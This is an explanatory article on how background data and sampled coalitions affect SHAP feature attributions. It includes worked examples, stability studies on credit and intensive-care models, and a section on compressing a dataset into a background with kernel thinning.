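# How background data and sampled coalitions affect Shapley explanations, and how to check them

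## How a Shapley explanation uses background data and coalitions

A Shapley explanation explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. It takes the number the model produced for a single case, such as a loan applicant's estimated risk of default, and divides it among the input features (income, age, existing debts and so on), giving each a positive or negative share. Any such division is called a feature attribution, and the shares are called attributions. Attributions can matter legally. A creditor in the United States who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using a Shapley calculation to select them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this proposal in detail.

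The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players share what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. If the profit is known for every possible group of employees, one can work out how much each person adds to each group and pay everyone the average of what they add. Other researchers had already applied the Shapley value to model predictions when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combined several existing methods in one framework called SHAP,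 for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Most people now encounter Shapley explanations through the software package of the same name.

### Coalitions and background rows

In a model, the features are the players. A coalition is a subset of the features that the calculation treats as present, and the rest are absent. A company can operate with half its staff, but most models cannot accept an input with half its values missing, so the calculation has to fill in values for the absent features.

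Absent features are filled in with values from other data points, called background rows. Together these rows form the background dataset, and the population they represent is the background distribution. Combining the explained case with a background row gives a hybrid input. Suppose the explained case is an applicant aged 60 with an income of 20,000, and the background row has an age of 25 and an income of 90,000. If the coalition contains only age, the hybrid input is a 60-year-old with an income of 90,000. The data may contain no such person, but the model's output for this input is still used in the explanation.

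The value function turns these outputs into one figure per coalition. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the explained case, $B$ for the background dataset, and $(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ for the hybrid input that keeps the values of $x$ on the features in coalition $S$ and takes the rest from row $b$. Then

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

When the coalition contains every feature, nothing needs filling and $v$ equals the prediction $f(x)$. When the coalition is empty, each hybrid input is a background row, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average prediction over the background, called the base value.

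The explanation averages the model's outputs for the background rows, which can differ from the model's output for the average row. For a model that multiplies two features, the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) have an average output of 0.5, but their average row, (0.5, 0.5), has an output of 0.25. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) identifies linear models as the exception, where one average row gives the same result as many separate rows.

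The formula above is the marginal, or "interventional", value function. It fills in the absent features from the background data, regardless of the values of the present ones. If the coalition includes an age of 60, it uses the same incomes as it would for an age of 25. The conditional, or "observational", value function fills in the absent features from their distribution given the present ones, so for an age of 60 it averages over the incomes of 60-year-olds.

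The conditional and marginal versions give the same attributions when the features are statistically independent but can differ otherwise, and researchers disagree about which to prefer. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming independence, so their general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, computes the marginal version in practice.

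### The Shapley formula

When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, it switches from its background values to its value in the explained case, and the average output moves from $v(S)$ to $v(S \cup \{i\})$. The size of that move, with its sign, is the feature's marginal contribution. In most models this depends on what else is present. A high income may matter a good deal for an applicant with large debts and hardly at all for one with none. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions that leave it out. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features,

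$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If the features are switched on one at a time in a random order, the weight of $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to order those after it, out of $n!$ orders in all. So $\phi_i$ is the average change that feature $i$ makes when it is switched on.

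With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two coalitions with one other feature has 1/6, and the coalition of both other features has 1/3. Every size of coalition thus receives the same total weight. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) shows this by writing the weight as $1/n$ divided by the number of coalitions of that size. When there are many features, a single very small or very large coalition therefore counts for far more than one of medium size. With 20 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, while the 92,378 coalitions of nine features share that same amount.

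Adding up the attributions gives a fixed total. In any one order, the steps lead from $v(\varnothing)$, with nothing switched on, to $v(N)$, with everything switched on, and the intermediate values cancel. Averaging over the orders does not disturb this, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing).$$

The attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and others call it "efficiency" or "completeness".

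Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule with this property and three others: players who contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never contributes receives nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this theorem, which advocates often cite to justify the method, is a weaker justification than it seems because it applies only after someone has chosen a value function. Filling in the absent features differently gives a different value function with its own unique Shapley values, so the theorem does not determine which background to use.

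### A model with two features

A small example shows how much the explanation depends on that choice. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the explained case $x = (2, 3)$, so the prediction is 6. The two features give four coalitions. For each coalition, the table lists the hybrid inputs and outputs for two background rows, (0, 0) and (1, 0). The last column gives the average output when the background dataset contains both rows.

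| Features present | Hybrid input with (0, 0) | Output | Hybrid input with (1, 0) | Output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 3) | 0 | (1, 3) | 3 | 1.5 |
| both | (2, 3) | 6 | (2, 3) | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the only background row is (0, 0). The two features can be added in two orders, each with weight 1/2. Adding $x_1$ first doesn't change the output, because $x_2$ is still 0, and adding $x_2$ then raises the output by 6. In the other order, $x_2$ adds 0 and $x_1$ adds 6. Averaging the two orders gives attributions of (3, 3).

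With (1, 0) as the background point instead, $x_1$ again adds 0 if it arrives first, and $x_2$ then adds 6. If $x_2$ arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, because $x_1$ is already 1, and $x_1$ then adds the remaining 3. The attributions are (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 for $x_2$. The second feature now has three times the share of the first, although the model and the prediction are the same.

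With both rows in the background, the last column gives (0 + 4.5)/2 = 2.25 for $x_1$ and (6 + 1.5)/2 = 3.75 for $x_2$. This is the average of the single-row results, (3, 3) and (1.5, 4.5). Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that marginal Shapley values over a background are always the average of the values computed against each of its rows separately.

In all three versions, the base value is 0 and the attributions sum to 6, so all three would pass a check that the base value matches the model's average prediction and that the attributions add up. The base value depends only on the first line of the table, where the background rows go into the model unmixed. The attributions differ only because of the third line, where (0, 3) gives 0 and (1, 3) gives 3. A correct base value is therefore no evidence that the background is right, because a sample of rows can reproduce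 the average prediction exactly and still supply the wrong values for the hybrid inputs.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same model to explain the case (1, 1). The attributions are (0.5, 0.5) when the background row is (0, 0), and (0, 1) when it is (1, 0). The first feature gets zero in the second comparison because it has the same value in the case and the background row. Sarpong and Commey consider both answers correct and write that "they answer different comparison questions".

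### Why software samples both

Each feature is either present or absent, so $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions, and each coalition requires an average over every background row. Explaining a single prediction with 10 features and 100 background rows therefore requires about 102,000 hybrid inputs. With 20 features and the same 100 rows, it requires about 105 million. Special algorithms avoid the full count for some kinds of model, such as linear models and decision trees, but a method that has to work for any model cannot rely on them.

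Exact calculation is practical only for a small number of features. SHAP's documentation recommends its exact method for fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background. The *Kernel SHAP* manual page for kernelshap, a package for the statistical language R, advises against going much above ten. Even ten features can take a long time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 predictions of a ten-feature credit model using 100 background rows and all 1,024 coalitions, which took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

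Software therefore limits both the background rows and the coalitions it uses. SHAP's standard routine for filling in tabular features keeps at most 100 background rows unless the user raises the limit, and the R package describes 50 to 500 rows as typical. For $n$ features, Kernel SHAP tests $2n + 2048$ coalitions by default, according to SHAP's documentation. With 20 features, that is 2,088 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.2 per cent. Kernel SHAP then fits a weighted linear regression to the results and uses its coefficients as the attributions. A simple function fitted to a model's outputs on sampled coalitions is called a surrogate.

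For up to eight features, the R package calculates values that are exact only "regarding the selected background data". The calculation includes all the coalitions, but the background rows may still be a small sample from a much larger dataset.

### Two meanings of "representative"

Users want the rows and coalitions in the calculation to be representative. "Representative" has two meanings here, and a sample can be representative in one sense but not the other.

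The first demand is accuracy, which requires samples large and balanced enough to keep estimation error small. The model, the input, the value function and the background distribution together determine exactly one correct set of Shapley values, called the target attribution. Estimation error is the gap between the target attribution and the computed attributions that comes from using finite samples.

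Suppose the background distribution in the product example is half (0, 0) and half (1, 0). The target attribution is then (2.25, 3.75). If a fraction $p$ of the sampled rows are (1, 0), the first feature's attribution is $3 - 1.5p$. For example, seven such rows in a sample of ten give 1.95 instead of 2.25. The typical error is about 0.24 with ten rows and 0.08 with a hundred. Sampling the coalitions adds further error. With the row (0, 0) and only one of the two feature orders, the result is (0, 6) or (6, 0), while the correct answer is (3, 3). These wrong answers also sum to 6 because the intermediate steps cancel within every order, so checking the sum does not reveal the coalition error here, just as checking the base value does not reveal the error from sampling rows.

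Merrick and Taly found an error large enough to matter in practice when explaining a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. For one prediction of 210 rentals, 100 random background rows gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set as background, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. When the exact target can't be computed, studies often compare results from smaller backgrounds with a full-background reference, which is the set of attributions computed with all the available data. Hwang and colleagues note that this reference can itself be approximate if it is computed from a sample of coalitions.

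The second requirement is that the target should match the reader's question, and more sampling does not help with this. If the reader wants to know what separates the case from (0, 0), the right answer in the product example is (3, 3), but larger samples from the half-and-half population will converge on (2.25, 3.75). If the target is instead defined by the half-and-half population, (3, 3) is off by 0.75 per feature. Hwang and colleagues accordingly treat the background distribution as part of the quantity being estimated, not as a numerical setting.

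The background data determines what a prediction is compared with. When the background is the whole dataset, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the attributions as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. The paper adds that there may be no actual case with that average output. Merrick and Taly prefer that the user choose the comparison deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, because a comparison with every essay answers a vaguer question.

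Even a common default background, such as a row of zeros, is a choice that can change the attributions. Chen shows this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For the same man and an equivalent model, gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1. The attributions differ because the row of zeros represents a man in the first case and a woman in the second. The example involves no sampling, so estimation error plays no part.

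Even a perfectly estimated mean attribution can hide a feature's importance. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day has a mean attribution of only about 3, yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60 per cent of the comparisons with single background rows. The mean is a poor guide to whether the hour matters to this prediction because the positive and negative values cancelled.

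Many studies also judge explanations by faithfulness, which is how well the attributions describe the model's behaviour. This definition is loose, and researchers measure faithfulness in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight measures. One of them, comprehensiveness, removes the explanation's highest-ranked features, and a larger fall in the model's score counts as better. Sufficiency keeps only those features, and a score that stays high counts as better. Infidelity measures how closely the attributions predict the changes in output when the inputs change. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

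Even a single faithfulness measure can rank two explanations differently depending on what replaces the removed features. A simple test on the product model removes each feature in turn, compares the fall in output with that feature's attribution, and adds up the squared gaps, so a lower score means a more faithful explanation. If removed features become 0, the output falls by 6 each time, and (3, 3) is more faithful, scoring 18 against 22.5 for (1.5, 4.5). If they take their values from the row (1, 0), the output falls by 3 and 6, and (1.5, 4.5) is more faithful, scoring 4.5 against 9 for (3, 3). A faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it and what replaced the removed features.

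## Credit and medical models explained repeatedly with different background rows

The most direct way to see how much an explanation depends on its background rows is to recompute it with newly drawn rows. If the model and the explained case stay the same, any change in the attributions comes from the explanation method. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this for a medical model in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, and researchers have since repeated it on credit data with better controls.

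### An intensive-care model explained with redrawn backgrounds

Yuan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Their data covered 44,918 admissions, of which 3,958 ended in death. They set aside 13,476 admissions to explain and took background rows from the rest. For each background size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 backgrounds and used each one to explain the predictions for all 13,476 admissions.

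The software was DeepExplainer, the SHAP package's tool for neural networks. It compares the case with each background row, layer by layer through the network, and averages the results over the rows. This only approximates the Shapley values, but it doesn't sample coalitions, so only the background rows changed between runs.

For each patient and feature, Yuan and colleagues computed the variance of the attribution's absolute value over the 100 runs, then summed each feature's variances across all patients. The table shows four of their 21 features.

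| Feature | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 271.31 | 44.27 | 24.13 |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 |
| Sodium | 60.20 | 6.54 | 2.65 |

Dividing by the number of patients and taking the square root gives a typical standard deviation for one patient. For age, it fell from about 0.107 with 100 background rows to 0.029 with 1,000.

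A fall of roughly this size is expected because an explanation with $m$ background rows is the average of $m$ single-row explanations. If a single-row attribution has variance $\sigma^2$ and the rows are independent draws, the average has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so ten times as many rows should reduce the variance to a tenth. In the experiment, the variance for age fell by a factor of 14. The median factor over the 21 features was 13, with a range from 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium. Most of the fall beyond the expected factor of 10 occurred between 100 and 500 rows. From 500 to 1,000 rows, the variance for age almost exactly halved, as expected. The larger early fall may have occurred because a few patients with extreme values can dominate a small background, which makes a variance estimated from 100 runs unreliable.

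The standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of background rows, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows and about four times the computing time. SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer mistakenly gives this rate for the variance. It describes 100 rows as giving a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one.

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the features kept their order of importance. In each run they ranked the features by total absolute attribution over all patients, and they compared all 4,950 pairs of rankings. They cut each ranking into quarters and scored each quarter in two ways. The Jaccard index is the number of features that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts matching pairs of neighbouring features. If a quarter is a, b, c in one ranking and a, c, b in the other,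 its Jaccard index is 1 because the members are the same, but its BLEU score is 0 because no neighbouring pair matches.

With 100 background rows, the average Jaccard index was 0.868 and the average BLEU score was 0.432. With 1,000 rows, they rose to 0.924 and 0.644. Features therefore tended to stay in the same quarter of the ranking, but their exact order kept changing even with the largest background.

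The middle of the ranking was the least stable part. With 1,000 background rows, the BLEU scores for the four quarters of the ranking, from top to bottom, were 0.657, 0.476, 0.624 and 0.818, and the Jaccard scores had the same U-shape. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in between. Part of the pattern may come from the scoring. A feature can leave a middle quarter by moving up or down, but it can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction, so the middle quarters would tend to score worse even if every feature were equally unstable.

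The experiment used one dataset and one network, and the rankings summarised thousands of patients. A person who receives an explanation usually wants to know about a single prediction, and averaging over patients can't stabilise its ranking.

### Separating the explanation's randomness from the model's

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models to predict credit card defaults in a dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese accounts, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The models separated defaulters from other customers about equally well. Their SHAP rankings agreed on some features but not on others, depending on how important the feature was. This resembles the medical result, but here the models themselves differed, so a change in the ranking could accurately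 reflect a change in the model.

Hwang and colleagues designed their experiments to keep these two sources of change apart. In one set of runs they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed. In the other they kept the trained model and changed the explainer's seed, which selects new background rows. They used four datasets:

- German Credit, 988 loan applicants with 16 features.
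- Diabetes, 392 patients with eight features.
- ACS Income, 45,960 people from an American census survey with eight features.
- Give Me Some Credit, 45,000 borrowers with ten features, 6.7 per cent of whom fell seriously behind on payments.

On each dataset they trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up many small trees), a standard neural network, and FT-Transformer (which applies the transformer architecture to tables). The main experiments used 100 background rows and five seeds. Comparing every pair of the five runs gave ten comparisons for each explained case.

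Redrawing the background changed the explanations more than retraining the model did on the two large datasets, but generally less on the two small ones. This result depends on using 100 background rows, because a larger background reduces the variation from redrawing but not the variation from retraining.

Changing the explainer's seed might also change which coalitions the software samples, so the background might not be the only cause of differences between runs. This is not a problem for Kernel SHAP on three of the datasets, because Hwang and colleagues allowed enough coalitions to include every one (256 for Diabetes and ACS Income, and 1,024 for Give Me Some Credit). A SHAP notebook likewise describes the package's Kernel SHAP routine as exact for small numbers of features. Since the model was also fixed, only the background rows could make these runs differ.

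German Credit, by contrast, has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, and the budget of 1,024 covers 1.6 per cent of them. A new seed could change both the background rows and the sampled coalitions. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control all the randomness in the coalition sampling. They found similar patterns with Permutation SHAP, which switches features on in random orders, but they had not verified that they controlled its internal seed either.

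### How often the top features changed

Whether two explanations count as different depends on the measure. The simplest is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between attributions. This distance can be tiny even when the ranking of features changes. If four features have attributions of 0.050, 0.049, 0.048 and 0.047, raising the last by 0.002 produces a distance of only 0.002 but moves that feature into the top three.

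Top-$k$ Jaccard distance detects such changes. It is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two sets of $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions, regardless of their order within each set. If one run puts age, income and debts in the top three and another puts age, income and savings there, the sets share two of four distinct features, and the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. With two replacements the distance is 0.8, and with three it is 1, so these are the only possible non-zero values for a top three.

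Rank-biased overlap (RBO) accounts for the order of the features. At each depth $\ell$, it computes the share $A_\ell$ of features that the two top-$\ell$ lists have in common. It then averages these shares with weights proportional to $p^{\ell-1}$, so agreement near the top counts most. Hwang and colleagues used 1 − RBO as the distance and set $p$ to 0.9 for ten features. With this setting, swapping the first and second features gives a distance of 0.1, and swapping the third and fourth gives about 0.03. Top-3 Jaccard distance is 0 for the first swap and 0.5 for the second.

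The table shows results for FT-Transformer with 100 random background rows. Each percentage is the share of run pairs that disagreed. Hwang and colleagues give no figure for the leading feature on ACS Income.

| Dataset | Coalitions used | Different top-3 set | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,024 of 65,536 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | all 256 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | all 256 | 24% | – |
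| Give Me Some Credit | all 1,024 | 49% | 42.9% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the runs disagreed mostly about features ranked below first. On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all agree on the top feature for 67.7 per cent of borrowers. The calculation for this dataset used every coalition, so the choice of 100 background rows was enough to change which feature an explanation ranked first.

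The likely reason is that many attributions on this dataset are small and close together, so a slight shift reorders them. Hwang and colleagues say this explanation fits the data but do not claim to have established it. The 42.9 per cent figure covers all 9,000 test cases, but most borrowers in the dataset repaid without serious trouble, and a lender would have little reason to send them a notice of refusal. The rate among refused applicants could therefore be higher or lower.

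A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Explanations generally differed more for predictions near 50 per cent, but on Give Me Some Credit several types of model had less stable rankings for predictions below 10 or above 90 per cent. In German Credit, one applicant had a predicted probability of 94 per cent of being a bad risk, yet the five explanations for that applicant each gave a different set of top three features (see the ranges below).

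| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

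The explanation given to an applicant might mention existing credits in only one of five runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting a "stable core" of features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs. No feature meets that standard for this applicant, while the median applicant in the dataset has three that do. Because German Credit requires coalition sampling, the background may account for only part of the variation between runs.

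Longer lists of reasons change more often. For FT-Transformer on German Credit, the set of top two reasons differed in 14.3 per cent of comparisons and the set of top five in 45.7 per cent, averaged over four ways of choosing background rows.

Conditional Shapley values also vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues estimated them five times on Diabetes, using different seeds. Averaged over two neural models, the top-three feature sets matched in 83.9 per cent of comparisons, against 77.0 per cent for marginal Shapley values. The two estimators had different sampling budgets, so the gap does not show that conditioning itself improves stability.

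### Comparing the disagreement with chance

A distance of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what distance random variation would produce. Hwang and colleagues therefore built two reference models, one for magnitudes and one for rankings. They counted two explanations as disagreeing when the distance between them exceeded the lowest average distance that the corresponding reference model gave over a range of settings.

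For magnitudes they used the Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the features. Suppose a top group of $r$ features receives an average share $\rho$ of the total $T$. Each feature in that group then has an average share $m_i$ of $\rho/r$, and each of the other $n-r$ features has one of $(1-\rho)/(n-r)$. Two independent random divisions $X$ and $Y$ have an expected squared distance of

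$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2 = 2T^2\cdot\frac{1-\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2}{1+\kappa}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps the divisions closer to their average. The threshold is the square root of this expression. With 100 rows, the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to zero for every dataset and model, so the explanations looked stable by this measure.

The threshold was generous, however. Hwang and colleagues set $T$ to 0.4 for all four datasets and let $\rho$ go up to 0.8 and $\kappa$ up to 15. For ten features with a top group of three, the lowest threshold is about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation that used the full training data, so attributions could move ten times that far and still pass.

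For rankings, Hwang and colleagues used the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and multiplies another ranking's probability by a factor $q$ for each pair of features it reverses. With $q = 0.3$, a ranking with one pair reversed is 30 per cent as likely as the central one. They tried $q$ values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. For German Credit, the lowest average top-3 distance was 0.298.

The smallest possible non-zero distance is 0.5, so any change to the top three exceeds that threshold. The 24 to 49 per cent in the earlier table are therefore the shares of comparisons in which the set changed, as Hwang and colleagues point out in their appendix. These shares are no higher than the Mallows model would produce. With $q = 0.3$, a ranking drawn from the model keeps the central top three with a probability of about 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.973, or 62 per cent. Two such rankings have the same top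 three 43 per cent of the time, including cases where both depart from the central top three in the same way. They differ the other 57 per cent of the time, more often than FT-Transformer's explanations did on any of the four datasets.

Hwang and colleagues also based the settings partly on their results, choosing values near $q = 0.4$ to match the variability they had observed and $T$ to match the average size of the attributions. They describe the reference models as yardsticks, not as an account of how explanations really vary. The contrast between stable magnitudes and unstable rankings is partly due to a lenient threshold for magnitudes and a strict one for rankings. The leading-feature results avoid this problem because they are raw counts with no threshold.

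Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure that needs no model of random rankings. They run an explainer 50 times on the same case and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. An explanation is $k$-stable if the distributions of its top $k$ features hardly overlap, so that their order can be trusted. With their usual cut-off of 0.9, and assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal width, two features' attributions must lie about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the gap between two features is half as large, separating them takes four times as many rows.

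In experiments by Conti and colleagues, SHAP's attributions on the Diabetes and Churn datasets were practically identical in all 50 runs, which gave it perfect stability. They explain this by the large sample size. The result doesn't show that the explanation would stay the same with different background rows, because attributions that match this closely give no sign that the rows changed between runs.

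SHAP users can get the same false reassurance by accident. By default, SHAP's sampling function draws 100 rows with a random seed of 0. Running the same code again on the same data therefore selects the same rows, so repeated runs test the effect of the background rows only if the user changes the seed.

### Larger backgrounds

Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of background rows from 25 to 1,600. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons with different top-three sets fell from 49 per cent with 100 random rows to 19 per cent with 1,600. By the square-root rule, sixteen times as many rows should cut the typical error to a quarter, which is enough to make many rankings stable, but features with nearly equal attributions can still swap ranks. In the experiments, some intermediate numbers of rows did no better than smaller ones.

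The two small datasets allowed all the training data to be used as background. For Diabetes, using all 313 rows and all 256 coalitions left nothing to sample, so the disagreement vanished, as expected. For German Credit, even with all 790 rows, repeated explanations of the two neural models still gave different top-three sets in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons. Because the background was complete, these differences point to the sampling of coalitions.

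Averaging repeated runs also improves the explanation when the calculation covers every coalition. The average of five explanations from separate sets of 100 rows equals one explanation from all 500, because each explanation is an average over its background rows. A report can therefore give the average as the explanation and use the spread to show how far off a single run might have been. With random rows, the average gets closer to the full-background reference with more runs.

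### K-means backgrounds are repeatable but further from the reference

Replacing the random sample with a summary of the data can make explanations steadier without adding rows. K-means clustering groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. SHAP's documentation suggests it for larger problems. Hwang and colleagues used 100 centres, moved each coordinate to the nearest value observed for that feature, and weighted the centres by cluster size in Kernel SHAP. The explanations hardly changed from run to run.

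They were also further from the full-background reference. On Give Me Some Credit, their average distance was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, roughly three to eight times the 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. The top three features differed from the reference in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

Some of that distance may have another cause for the neural models. Hwang and colleagues produced the reference explanations in separate runs, and for some neural models the attributions and base value added up to different predictions in the two sets of runs. The gap reached 0.216 for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. The tree models did not have this problem. For the decision tree, the set of top three features differed from the reference in 89 per cent of comparisons with K-means backgrounds, 6 per cent with random rows and 16 per cent with CTE, a compression method that selects 100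 actual rows to match the full data.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone who uses more than 90 per cent of their credit limit and 0 for everyone else. The background contains four people who use 50, 60, 70 and 100 per cent, so the model's average output for them is 0.25. K-means might put all four in one cluster with a centre at 70 per cent, where the output is 0. Credit use is the model's only feature, so its Shapley value is the prediction minus the base value. For an applicant who uses 95 per cent, that is 0.75 with the four people as background and 1 with the centre. Weighting the centre by four makes no difference because it is the only background row. Every run that finds the same cluster gives 1 again.

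Whether the extra 0.25 is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to compare. If a bank tells applicants that it has compared them with its past customers, the target attribution is 0.75, and the K-means answer has a bias that repeated runs will neither reveal nor average out. If the bank defines the background as the cluster centres, the correct attribution is 1. Hwang and colleagues therefore describe their results as distances from a chosen reference, not as absolute errors. But few applicants would recognise a comparison with cluster centres, since a centre assembled one feature at a time need not match any real customer.

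## Compressing a dataset into a small background

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) summarises a dataset with real rows rather than K-means centres. Its method, compress then explain (CTE), picks a few rows whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset, then runs the usual explainer with those rows as the background. Picking the rows requires only the inputs and no model evaluations, so the same rows can be used for any model that takes those inputs.

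### Measuring how far a background is from its dataset

A small background is a good substitute for the dataset if averages over the two agree. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest disagreement over a whole family of functions. For a dataset $P$ and a background $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{z\in P}h(z)-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{z\in Q}h(z)\right|.$$

The family depends on a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two rows are. The Gaussian kernel, $k(y,z)=\exp(-\|y-z\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. If $z$ is fixed, the kernel is a bump centred on $z$, and the family contains the smooth functions that one can build by adding up such bumps. A function's norm, $\|h\|$, is larger if the function is taller or varies more sharply, so the limit of 1 restricts the comparison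 to gentle functions.

The largest disagreement, the MMD, has a formula, so it can be computed without searching through the functions. Its square is the average similarity within $P$, plus the average similarity within $Q$, minus twice the average similarity between $P$ and $Q$.

Take again the four people who use 50, 60, 70 and 100 per cent of their credit limit, and set $\sigma$ to 20 percentage points. Two people 10 points apart then have a similarity of 0.88, and two people 50 points apart have 0.04. Suppose the background is the pair 50 and 70. The average similarity is 0.609 within the four, 0.803 within the pair and 0.668 between them, counting each person's similarity of 1 with themselves. The squared MMD is 0.609 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.668 = 0.076, so the MMD is 0.28. There are three ways to split the four people into pairs:

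| Split | MMD between either pair and all four |
|---|---|
| 50, 60 and 70, 100 | 0.44 |
| 50, 100 and 60, 70 | 0.35 |
| 50, 70 and 60, 100 | 0.28 |

Both halves of a split are always equally far from the full dataset, because an excess in one half leaves an equal shortage in the other. The best split interleaves low and high values.

### Kernel thinning

There are more than $10^{60}$ ways to choose 32 of 1,024 rows, so an exhaustive search is impossible. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, an algorithm from *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021).

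1. Take the rows two at a time and send one of each pair to each half. A weighted coin decides which goes where, and the weights favour the assignment that keeps the halves alike.
2. Split each half in the same way, and continue until the sets have the desired size. Five rounds turn 1,024 rows into 32 candidate sets of 32 rows.
3. Add one ordinary sample, such as a random one, to the candidates. Compute each candidate's MMD from the full dataset and keep the lowest.
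4. Go through the chosen set row by row, replacing each row with whichever row of the full dataset gives the lowest MMD.

When the four people are in the order 50, 60, 70, 100, the pairing in step 1 rules out the worst split in the table, because 50 and 60 must go to different halves. The coin toss is then more likely to put 70 with 50. Selection happens only after all the splitting, because the two halves of a single split always tie.

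The full algorithm compares every row with every other, which is slow for large datasets. Baniecki and colleagues used a faster version, Compress++, which reduced 20,000 rows to 128 in less than a second.

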